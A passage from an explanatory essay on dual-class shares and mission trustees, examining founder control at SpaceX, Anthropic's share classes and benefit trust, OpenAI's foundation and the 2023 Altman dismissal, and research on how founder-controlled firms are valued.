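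The Council of Institutional Investors applied the policy to Musk in June 2026. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to him and the SpaceX board, the council and officials from more than a dozen member funds asked for a single class of voting stock or, failing that, a sunset clause. They accepted that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value," but objected that unequal votes tend to entrench managers and reduce shareholder value over time, because a board that answers to the owners is better placed to correct mistakes.

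The council also objected to a term in SpaceX's charter that closely fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's list. The term gives up the company's claim to certain business opportunities that come to Musk and leaves him free to compete with the company. Musk would keep every dollar an opportunity earned if he took it to a business he owned outright, but only 42 cents of each dollar if he left it with SpaceX. The council asked for an independent review of such conflicts.

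Independent review may not offer much protection when the founder chooses the reviewers. *Controllers Unbound* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) examines SB 21, a recent Delaware law that makes it easier for companies to approve deals in which a controller has a personal interest. Unless the deal forces out the other shareholders, approval by two independent directors is enough. The controller can interview candidates until he finds two who are likely to agree with him, and can replace them if they don't. SB 21 doesn't apply to SpaceX, a Texas corporation, but Bebchuk and Kastiel name Texas as another state that puts only weak limits on controllers.

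*Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, uses Uber to illustrate the danger of relying on directors. Uber's board approved an acquisition without looking into warnings about the theft of Google's intellectual property, and Uber later gave Google stock worth $245 million to settle the dispute. One bad deal can't show that controlled boards are worse than others. Fisch (2026), a law professor who commented on *Controllers Unbound*, asked whether the lawsuits that SB 21 discourages had been worth their cost. Many critics consider shareholder litigation excessive, and she described the evidence as mixed.

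### What defenders answer

Defenders reply that nobody forced investors to buy. SpaceX disclosed its terms, and The Texas Lawbook described the offering as a test of investors' right to "knowingly make a bad bargain." Some of the protests also look half-hearted. *SpaceX IPO* (2026), a blog post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, called the institutions' usual strategy "buy now, whine later" and cited a press report that the asset manager BlackRock had ordered $5 billion of the stock.

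The argument from consent is weaker for people who own SpaceX through index funds. The *Letter to SpaceX* by Levine, DiNapoli and Frost explains that public pension funds invest heavily in funds that track the whole American market. Once SpaceX joins the main indexes, those pension funds will own it whatever they think of its charter. Even investors who chose a stock may see its terms change later, as nearly happened to Facebook's shareholders in 2016.

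Many economists would add that a lower share price compensates investors for the founder's control. Dennis Sheehan, a finance professor who commented on the paper by Bebchuk and colleagues when it appeared, thought buyers of low-vote stock probably pay little enough to protect themselves. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion if its founder cared only about profit, and investors expect him to spend $10 billion on other things. They will pay $78.3 billion for 87% of it instead of $87 billion and earn a fair return, while the founder bears the loss in advance through the lower price.

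The discount compensates the investors but doesn't restrain the founder. Once he has sold the shares, each further dollar he spends on his own aims still costs him 13 cents. He could get a better price by accepting limits in the charter, but only if investors understand what the limits are worth. Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt that they do, and say institutions badly underestimate the harm controllers can cause. Adams and Ferreira are more willing to trust the market. They see the growth of dual-class shares at venture-backed, founder-led companies as a challenge to the view that the shares mainly entrench founders.

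Sheehan and a colleague also found that majority shareholders frequently own 60%, 70% or 80% of a company when 50.1% would give them control, which would be odd if they meant to exploit the other shareholders. Zuckerberg, too, owns more of Meta than he needs to control it. But Sheehan's evidence came from owners who bear most of their own losses, and the 2016 plan suggests that Zuckerberg at least wanted the option to own much less.

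Reputation may restrain founders who expect to sell more stock. Bebchuk and colleagues cite South African research in which controllers with better reputations tended to own smaller stakes, as if investors trusted them with more freedom. They also describe Menatep, a Russian firm accused of stripping profits from an oil company's subsidiaries. When Menatep bought another oil company, shares in that company's subsidiary fell sharply. Bebchuk and Kastiel answer that the founder bears only his usual fraction of the loss when capital becomes more expensive, so the same inequality applies. They also think bad publicity does little to restrain controllers, especially at companies the press ignores. The press does cover AI companies, so their founders probably feel this pressure more than most.

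The successes of admired founders, which defenders can also point to, can't show that dual-class shares helped. Fortune (2026) named Warren Buffett, Michael Dell, Page and Brin among the successful business builders whose companies have dual-class shares, but such a list leaves out the founders who had the same protection and failed.

A better argument is that founders have large fortunes at stake. A founder with 13% of a company worth $1 trillion loses $1.3 billion whenever the stock falls by 1%. He would gain from a personal benefit worth $100 million to him as long as it cost the company less than $769 million, which is less than a tenth of 1% of its value. So ordinary self-indulgence is a minor problem at a company of that size, even if the founder's incentives are poor.

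Great wealth also makes it easier to pay for what one wants. This founder's stake is worth $130 billion, and he could give up a tenth of it for a place in history with little change in how he lives. If he were willing to lose that $13 billion, he would back a project that cost the company $100 billion. He might earn his place in history by building a dangerous system first or by refusing to build it.

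## The case for limits: expiry dates and mission trustees

A sunset clause can end unequal voting, so a founder's control doesn't have to be permanent. A few companies have also given votes or appointment rights to mission trustees, people with no financial stake in the company who use those powers to protect its stated purpose. Anthropic listed in November 2026 with a version of each.

### Control with an end date

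Bebchuk and Kastiel made the case for expiry dates in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They assumed for the sake of argument that founder control is good for a company at its IPO, and asked how long that stays true. Their leading example was Sumner Redstone, who at 93 controlled the media company Viacom with about 80% of the votes and 10% of the equity. Other shareholders had no way to remove him, even during a legal fight over his mental capacity.

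In their account, the benefits of control fade because a founder who understood one technology may not understand the next, and because founders grow old and leave their votes to heirs. The costs rise because founders tend to sell stock over the years, which widens the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity. This account fits evidence that dual-class companies lose value relative to others as they age.

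Founders also have little incentive to give up control once it stops being useful. Suppose unifying the share classes would add G to the value of a company's stock but deprive the founder of private benefits worth B. A founder who owns a fraction *a* of the equity gains only if *a*G is greater than B. With a 13% stake, unification would have to add $7.7 billion to the stock's value to make up for $1 billion of lost private benefits. With a 5% stake, it would have to add $20 billion. As a founder's stake shrinks, his control becomes more dangerous to the other shareholders and he becomes less willing to give it up.

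Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed ending unequal voting after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless independent shareholders vote to extend it. Other expiry clauses use different triggers, some of which a founder can avoid.

| Type of clause | What ends unequal voting | Can the founder avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | A fixed date | No, unless other shareholders agree to an extension |
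| Ownership | The founder's stake falls below a threshold | Yes, by keeping just enough stock |
| Transfer | The founder sells or gives away high-vote shares | Yes, by holding on to them |
| Age, death or departure | A birthday, a death or the end of the founder's job | Departure only |
| Periodic vote | Other shareholders vote to end it | Only by persuading them |

An ownership clause is weak if its threshold is low, and Bebchuk and Kastiel's later survey found that most controllers could keep control with less than 10% of the equity. A founder can also have the company pay for acquisitions and salaries with non-voting stock, which doesn't reduce his share of the votes. If the clause counts only his high-vote shares, he can sell all his other shares without triggering it. Transfer clauses usually convert only the shares that change hands, as at Alphabet, and many charters exempt transfers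 to family trusts. A clause that takes effect when the founder leaves his job gives him a reason to stay too long.

A fixed date is harder to escape, but it can fall at a bad time. A limit of ten years from the IPO would have expired in 2014 for Google and in 2022 for Facebook, by then renamed Meta, whose stock was in a slump that year. Investors deciding whether to extend Zuckerberg's control would have had to judge an unfinished plan after bad news, which is the problem Goshen and Hamdani describe. The approaching date can also do damage, because a founder who may soon face a takeover has to care about the share price again. In Stein's model, that tempts him to skip investments that outsiders can't see. Bebchuk and Kastiel answer that a founder with a good record can ask for an extension. That should reassure a founder whose plan is already making money, but not one whose plan needs another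 five years.

Expiry clauses have a more basic problem when it comes to mission spending, which is that they pass power to the shareholders when they take effect. If the worry is that investors would cut safety work whose benefits go to outsiders, a ten-year clause in a 2026 charter postpones the cut to 2036. Mission trustees are meant to limit the founder without putting investors in charge.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

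Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, proposed to sell 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each. None of the company's four other classes of common stock was for sale.

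| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits and value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
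| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

Class F is a single share whose power, unlike that of ordinary ten-vote stock, doesn't depend on how much of the company the founders own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. Those figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly 10% of Anthropic. They hold about 55% of the votes, 50.1% through the Class F share and about 5% through their Class A shares, so their wedge is about 45 percentage points.

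Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The founders would then together own about 2% of the company but still hold a majority of the votes, whereas a founder with 2% in ten-vote shares would have only 17% of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel worried about controllers with such small stakes. Acting together, the founders would gain from a $100 million private benefit unless it reduced the value of the stock by more than $5 billion, over six times the limit for a founder with Zuckerberg's stake. The gifts would also leave them with less to gain from putting profit ahead of the mission.

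Control belongs to the group, not to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. While all seven founders remain, any four of them can decide how to cast the 50.1%. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide. Amodei has some votes beyond his own because two charities that own stock have given him irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

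The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. This sunset clause has no date, and five of the seven founders would have to leave or die before it took effect. Before then, control could narrow to two people. With three founders left, two could cast the 50.1%, and those two would own less than 3% of the company even if they had given nothing away.

The trust's single Class T share has no expiry date. It lets five trustees choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Regular turnover addresses the complaint about aging founders, but a self-selecting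 board of trustees can still drift from its purpose with nobody outside to correct it.

The inequality that Bebchuk and his colleagues used for founders also applies to trustees, with *a* set to zero. A trustee with no equity will accept any loss to shareholders for any gain in what he cares about. This is the intended result if he cares about safety and judges it well, but if he cares about his reputation or his politics, he has no financial reason to hold back.

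### Who can overrule the trust

Before the IPO, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could dismiss the trustees through a "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter (2026) describe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Anthropic called it a failsafe and did not publish the full terms. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found no such power in the charter in force that October. The charter let Anthropic convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was then private.

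The weakness of an investor override is that someone could buy enough stock to reach the threshold, dismiss the trustees, cut the spending they had protected, and sell at a profit. The more stock a few large investors hold, the fewer people the buyer has to win over.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust after the IPO. The employees vote through Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in advance as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees who join a rival lose this stock. Class E carries no claim on profits, so it gives a raider little to buy.

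It is unclear whether investors kept a separate override. That depends on the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as a public exhibit in October. If the agreement still requires the old supermajority and counts all general votes, investors can't reach it without the founders, who cast 50.1% of those votes. Investors could dismiss the trustees against the founders' wishes only if the threshold counted Class A stock alone. Fried and Reiter described the trust as "partly insulated" from investors in May 2026, so it is safest to read that as a description of Anthropic before the IPO.

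The founders' voting majority was added late. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked existing shareholders to approve it. Many of them had invested when the company's leaders had no extra votes. They could refuse to approve the change, while investors who objected to it at the IPO could only decline to buy the Class A stock.

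### Directors, a sale and a dangerous model

The trust chooses four directors, and the founders' share decides the election of the other three. Public shareholders' votes affect the result only if the founders deadlock. Investors had a little more say before the IPO, when holders of voting preferred stock elected one director and common shareholders elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei.

The trust also has to fill its board seats to keep its majority. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. During those months its appointees were only three of the six remaining directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

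Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger. The trust's four directors could therefore block a sale, and so could the founders, by voting the Class F share against it. Outside investors can't force a sale on their own or stop one that the board and the founders both want.

The founders' votes and the trust's appointments only indirectly affect whether a model is withheld, because shareholders don't vote on product releases. According to the filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Executives decide, and the board supervises them. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a scholar of AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on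 whether to withhold a model.

Suppose Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous. They could advise him against it. If that failed, they would need their four directors to order a delay or dismiss him, and they might have to replace directors who refused. This could work if the dispute lasted months, but a release can happen in a day. Before the IPO, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave the trustees time to act. An equivalent rule for releases would make the trust's power over directors more useful.

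If Amodei wanted to hold back a profitable model and public shareholders objected, they would have no votes with which to remove him. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, however, he could still be removed by the trust's directors, unless the founders and employees overruled the trustees.

Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people, and pointed out that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. His view has some support, since the trustees have more experience in health, security, economics and physics than in AI safety research. Trustees with broad experience may be good at judging whether executives are honest with them. In some disputes that matters as much as technical knowledge, but it matters less when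 the dispute is about whether a test result shows that a model is dangerous.

### OpenAI and the dismissal that failed

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later added a business that could take investors' money. Since October 2025 that business has been a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. The foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, as OpenAI agreed in a memorandum with California's attorney general. On paper, this gives it more power than Anthropic's trust has, because founders and investors don't elect any of OpenAI's directors. The foundation doesn't quite fit the definition of a mission trustee, because it has a large financial stake in the company.

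The memorandum is also clearer than Anthropic's prospectus about withholding a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the foundation, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release the model, but the committee can overrule that decision.

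Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers these protections stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Those directors would be overseeing themselves. OpenAI has kept two of the foundation's directors partly outside this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

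OpenAI's board had already shown how little power its formal authority might give it. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so, and investors had no votes to reverse the decision. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, which had offered to hire them. Four days after his dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

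OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Most of the company's value lay in its staff and in computers that belonged to Microsoft, so losing both would have left the board in control of very little. Employees also had money at stake, because the value of their equity depended on the company's survival.

If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, founders and employees at Anthropic who objected to a dismissal could overrule the trust by voting, without threatening to resign. That would make a fight less destructive, but it would also give formal power to the kind of alliance between leaders and staff that defeated the OpenAI board.

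### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, think the danger of mission trustees is that they will use their power badly. They know of only three companies that have taken investors' money while letting self-appointed guardians override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. Patagonia and Bosch have mission owners but no outside investors to override. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have both, but their owners' missions fit well with making money.

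Ben & Jerry's founders kept control through dual-class shares after selling stock to the public in 1984. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have a separate board with a majority of independent directors, who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission," while Unilever ran operations and finance. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. Then in July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

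Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor got involved, and Unilever and the directors fought in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company's market value fell by more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently, including in the territories where the directors most objected to its sale. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble," because the directors harmed investors and brought about the opposite of their aim. They call the chance of this happening elsewhere "Ben & Jerry's risk."

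Fried and Reiter see OpenAI as the second case. The directors nearly destroyed the company and lost their seats, Altman ended up in charge, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose fully insulated guardians again. They add that a guardian at one company may do society little good, because rivals without guardians will rush to take up whatever it turns down.

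Two failures out of three is weak evidence because the number of cases is so small, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked for two decades before it failed. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.) The OpenAI case is a doubtful example. Fried and Reiter say the directors apparently acted at least partly to protect the safety mission, but an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. If the review is right, this was an ordinary dispute between a board and its chief executive that went unusually badly, and it is weaker evidence about people who put a mission above profit.

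A defender of mission trustees could argue that the guardians' aims suffered at both companies because the boards had too little power. Unilever controlled the business side of Ben & Jerry's and used that control to get around the directors, and OpenAI's staff and main supplier could leave. Fried and Reiter would presumably answer that more power would have meant larger losses for investors. That is a fair point about investors, but it doesn't show that the mission would have done worse. Fried and Reiter also leave open whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society.

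Their argument works best against guardians who act suddenly and without allies. The Ben & Jerry's directors made a public announcement that their partner had opposed, and OpenAI's directors were unprepared for the staff's reaction. Anthropic's trustees work through directors, who have a legal duty to weigh shareholders' interests along with the mission. This extra step gives everyone time to object, but it also slows the trustees in an emergency.

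### Guardians who do too little

The more common worry is that trustees will give way. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time "amoral drift". They argue that this can happen even if most shareholders are decent people. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by polluting. A small shareholder would gain $1,000 by accepting, but would give up $10,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone. If she thinks her shares have only a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth just 10 cents to her, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and managers who foresee this start polluting first to keep their jobs.

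Hart and Zingales list dual-class shares and foundation-style boards among the remedies, since both take the decision away from dispersed shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that these remedies address the wrong threat at AI companies, because shareholders are only one of the groups that want profit. Employees paid in stock want it too, as do the technology companies that supply computing power in return for a stake. The chapter calls these two groups "superstakeholders." AI companies depend on them more than most businesses do, because skilled researchers are scarce and only a few suppliers have enough computing power. The chapter cites Altman's reinstatement as a victory for both groups and predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep drifting toward profit.

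Anthropic's contracts are an example of this. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting stock, but Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A supplier with that kind of contract doesn't need to win a director election to influence the company. Even if the trustees appointed four directors who cared only about safety, those directors would still have to consider how delaying a model would affect the money coming in.

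Employees are harder to classify. Anthropic's staff own stock, which gives them a reason to want releases on time, and Class E gives them votes. But people who join a company partly for its safety mission may care about more than their stock, and they may notice a dangerous shortcut before any trustee does. If the Harvard chapter is right that equity pay is the source of the problem, employees who have small holdings or have already sold most of their stock should be more willing to side with the trust against a profitable release. If their Class E votes don't differ from those of colleagues with large holdings, equity pay probably doesn't drive how employees vote.

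The OpenAI episode doesn't settle the point, because employees may have wanted to protect their stock but may also have trusted Altman more than a board that gave them little explanation. A prediction of gradual drift is also hard to disprove, because almost any commercial decision can count as an example. A more specific prediction would be that trustees will fail to stop a release they believe is unsafe if stopping it would cost the company a great deal. What Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed or released is better evidence on that than their charters.

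Stein's point about spare cash suggests that having reserves should slow the drift. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, before its IPO. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Most of the difference will have to come from customers or investors, and trustees who hold back a model will reduce the revenue meant to pay for that computing power.

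## Do founder-controlled firms perform better or worse?

Researchers usually judge dual-class companies by Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Replacement cost is hard to observe, so most studies instead use the asset value listed in the company's accounts. If a company's shares and debts are worth a total of $30 billion and its accounts list $10 billion of assets, its q is 3. Investors pay three dollars for each dollar of assets because they expect the company to earn a lot from them.

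A company can have a high Tobin's q without being well run. Accounts leave out much of the value of research, software and reputation, so a software company tends to have a higher q than a steel mill, whoever controls them. Studies therefore adjust for industry, size and profitability, but they have still reached opposite conclusions about dual-class shares, partly because they looked at companies of different kinds and ages.

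### Companies are worth more when insiders own more

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies and studied the years from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders (officers and directors) held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. Because these shares differ at dual-class companies, the researchers could estimate separately how each affected company value. They found that Tobin's q rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their votes, as one would expect from the arithmetic of Bebchuk and his colleagues.

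It was harder to show whether ownership affected value or the reverse, because founders may keep more stock in companies they expect to do well. Economists try to address this with an instrument, something that affects whether a company has dual-class shares but has no other connection with its value. Gompers and colleagues used characteristics from the time of listing, such as whether the company was named after a person. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this works, because the founder or the founder's family is often still in charge of such a company, which can affect its value directly. The instruments were also weak: they predicted ownership too poorly to give reliable estimates. In the tests that used them, the harm from insiders' votes was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the benefit of their cash-flow rights mostly remained.

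Taking away founders' extra votes won't necessarily help if the real problem is that they own too little. Without ten-vote shares, Zuckerberg would have needed more than half of Meta's stock to keep his majority. He might have accepted losing control, or he might have sold less stock, leaving the company with less money from outside investors. Adams and Ferreira point out that founders who can't separate votes from equity may sell less stock.

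The list also covers an older kind of company. The best predictor of dual-class shares was a person's name in the company's name, followed by being in the media business. Ritter counts no dual-class companies among the 22 technology IPOs of 1980. Most of the technology founders who now dominate the debate took their companies public after the period Gompers and colleagues studied.

### Cash, pay and acquisitions

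Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to find out how insiders might be costing other shareholders money. They divided insiders' share of the votes by insiders' share of the cash-flow rights, and the ratio averaged 2.2 in their largest sample. The same ratio is about 2 for Musk at SpaceX, 4.5 for Zuckerberg at Meta, and between about 5 and 9 for Page and Brin at Alphabet.

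The table gives the effect of raising the ratio by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between companies. The standard deviation was about 2 in the cash and pay samples and 1.5 in the acquisitions sample.

| What they examined | Sample, 1995–2003 | Effect of the higher ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 503 companies | An extra dollar held by the company is worth 8 cents less to outside shareholders |
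| Chief executive's pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million more a year |
| Acquisitions | 410 deals by 189 companies | The buyer's low-vote stock does 1.04 percentage points worse around the announcement |

Large increases in capital spending also added less to shareholder value where the ratio was higher. All four results fit the idea that insiders with many votes and little equity spend other people's money less carefully.

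The pay result is least important for the largest technology companies. An extra million dollars is a lot next to the sample average of $3.5 million, but it would not matter to Meta's shareholders. Acquisitions can cost them far more. But the average deal in the sample raised the buyer's low-vote stock by about 1.4%, so the higher ratio took away most of the gain without turning the average deal into a loss.

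Masulis and colleagues also examined whether companies withdrew deals after investors reacted badly. Among the worst-received quarter of deals, they estimated a 9.3% chance of withdrawal when the buyer's ratio was low and 0.6% when it was high. Only 24 of the 434 deals in this test were withdrawn, so the estimates rest on few cases. A founder who ignores a falling share price may also be right, because the market's first reaction is only a forecast of how a deal will turn out. The entrepreneur Goshen and Hamdani describe wants control in order to go ahead when investors disagree.

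The researchers thought they had no credible instruments, so their results are mostly correlations. The ratio of insiders' voting rights to their cash-flow rights rises both when they gain votes and when they sell stock, so, as Adams and Ferreira note, the studies of cash, pay and acquisitions may be picking up the effect of low ownership.

### Why a low price can come with a good return

A company can be worth less because its founder controls it and still be a good investment. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), in *What's in a vote?*, studied 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, including 253 with dual-class shares. The dual-class companies' shares sold for less relative to earnings at the IPO and in each of the next five years, but their later stock returns and profits were not abnormally low.

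This fits Sheehan's point that buyers who foresee a founder's spending pay less for the stock. They can even earn more than a normal return if the price is also discounted for risk. Suppose a company could pay its shareholders $10 a share every year, which is worth $100 to investors who want a 10% return. They expect the founder to spend $1 of the $10 on his own aims, and they want a 12.5% return because he might take much more in some years. They will then pay only $72. The company is worth 28% less than it could be, yet its shareholders earn more than they would elsewhere. They do badly only if the founder costs them more than they expected when they bought.

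Anderson and colleagues (2023), whose study Adams and Ferreira review, followed companies in the Russell 3000 from 2001 to 2017 and found a pattern like the $72 case. Holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points more a year than shareholders in single-class companies without a controlling family. The researchers interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk that the family will exploit the low-vote shareholders.

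Founding families held the high-vote stock in 89% of the dual-class companies, so the effect of family control is hard to separate from the effect of the shares. The few dual-class companies without family control earned no extra return, while single-class family companies earned some, though less than dual-class family companies. This suggests that the extra return came from family control. It doesn't prove that the return compensated investors for risk, because returns would also be higher if founders were more skilled than the market realized.

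Returns matter most to someone deciding whether to buy SpaceX stock. But researchers can't use returns to tell whether Musk's control makes SpaceX more or less valuable, because the stock could earn a fair return either way. They have to compare valuations instead, and the result depends heavily on the companies' ages.

### A premium that fades

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) covers 8,277 American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, 695 of them with dual-class shares. In a simple comparison, the single-class companies had higher valuations at every age. But the dual-class companies were larger and older when they listed, and concentrated in different industries.

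The researchers therefore matched each dual-class company with a single-class company in the same industry that had listed within two years of it and had between half and twice its assets. If several companies qualified, they chose the one with the most similar return on assets. This gave them 563 pairs. At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20 and their matches had 2.81, a premium of 14%. The premium disappeared within about five years and became a discount about seven years after the IPO. After further adjustments, the dual-class companies' q was about 0.3 higher than their matches' at the start and about 0.2 lower at the end. The timing is approximate. In two of the three alternative tests, the discount began nine or more years after the IPO.

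Founders accounted for the early premium. For companies that listed from 1995 onward, Cremers and colleagues recorded whether a founder still held a top position, such as chief executive or chair. Among single-class companies, there was no clear difference in q between those with such a founder and those without. Dual-class companies with one had a q about 0.7 higher than single-class companies without one. Only companies whose founders were 49 or younger at the IPO had a premium, which averaged 0.57 over the first six years. Their valuations later fell the furthest, and by the seventh and eighth years they had lost more than the whole premium.

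Zuckerberg was 28 when Facebook listed, and Page and Brin were about 30 when Google did, so all three belong to the group with the early premium. Musk was in his mid-fifties at SpaceX's IPO, and the company was 24 years old, compared with a median of 11 for dual-class companies in the full sample. Averages are a poor guide to any one company, and Alphabet and Meta remain among the most valuable in the world long after their seventh year. But supporters of Musk's control can't simply apply to him a result that came from young founders of younger companies.

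The later discount fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about founders who sell their stock. Insiders' average wedge grew from about 15 percentage points at the IPO to 23 eight years later. By years seven and eight, companies whose wedge had grown had lost about 0.5 in q relative to single-class companies. Companies whose wedge hadn't grown had lost about 0.2, too little to distinguish from chance.

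The researchers had ownership data for 497 dual-class companies at the end of the IPO year but only 199 eight years later, because the others had merged, delisted or unified their shares. The discount therefore applies to the companies that survived with unequal votes. Acquisitions may have removed some of the best companies from the sample and failures some of the worst, and it is hard to know which had the larger effect.

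### What changed between 2019 and 2026

Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found a similar life cycle over a longer period, counting a company as young for its first 12 years on the stock market. Young dual-class companies had a 9% premium over comparable single-class companies, but their q fell by 10% more as they matured. Their profit margins, labor productivity and innovation also fell behind.

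Kim and Michaely have since replaced that paper with *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2026), written with Doron Levit. It confirms that the valuation premium fades but largely reverses the earlier finding on innovation.

| | 2019 version | 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-class companies | 920, from 1971 to 2015 | 1,151, from 1971 to 2022 |
| Main comparison | Dual-class and single-class companies at different ages | Companies before and after they change structure, against companies that don't |
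| Valuation | 9% premium when young, then a 10% greater decline | q rises by 0.21 on adoption, and the gain is gone after about ten years |
| Innovation | Falls behind as companies mature | Rises after adoption and stays higher |
| Stock price when a young company announces the change | Up 3.5% | Up 2.9% |
| Stock price when a mature company announces it | Down 1.2% | Down about 0.6% |
| View of sunset clauses | Favorable | Warns that they may weaken founders' incentives |

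The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues follows 186 companies that moved from one class of stock to two, and 224 that combined their share classes into one. The researchers measure innovation by how often later patents cite a company's patents. Citations rose after companies adopted dual-class shares, mainly because companies that had produced no cited patents began to produce some. Citations fell and stayed lower after companies moved to a single class.

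The new method or better data could explain the reversal. A widely used patent database had left out a disproportionate number of dual-class companies because it dropped patents that matched more than one class of a company's stock. Kim and colleagues filled the gap with data from another source. Two of the 2019 paper's authors have now replaced its result, which critics still citing the paper use to show that founder control eventually harms innovation.

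Their explanation for the life cycle differs from Stein's. They assume that a founder puts years of work into one company, and that shareholders can dismiss him once the work is done. A founder who foresees this works less hard. Dual-class shares let him stay and enjoy private benefits. These benefits reward him for building the company, but they take a growing share of its cash as he becomes entrenched.

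Some invented numbers fit their model. A founder keeps 25% of a company. With equal votes, he gets 25 cents of every dollar of value he creates. With dual-class shares, he takes a growing part of the company's cash flow, which starts at nothing and slowly approaches 25%. Over the company's whole life this comes to 12.5 cents of each dollar of value. Each dollar he takes is worth only 65 cents to him, because a perquisite is worth less than cash. His reward for creating a dollar of value is now

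0.25 × 87.5 + 0.65 × 12.5 = 30 cents.

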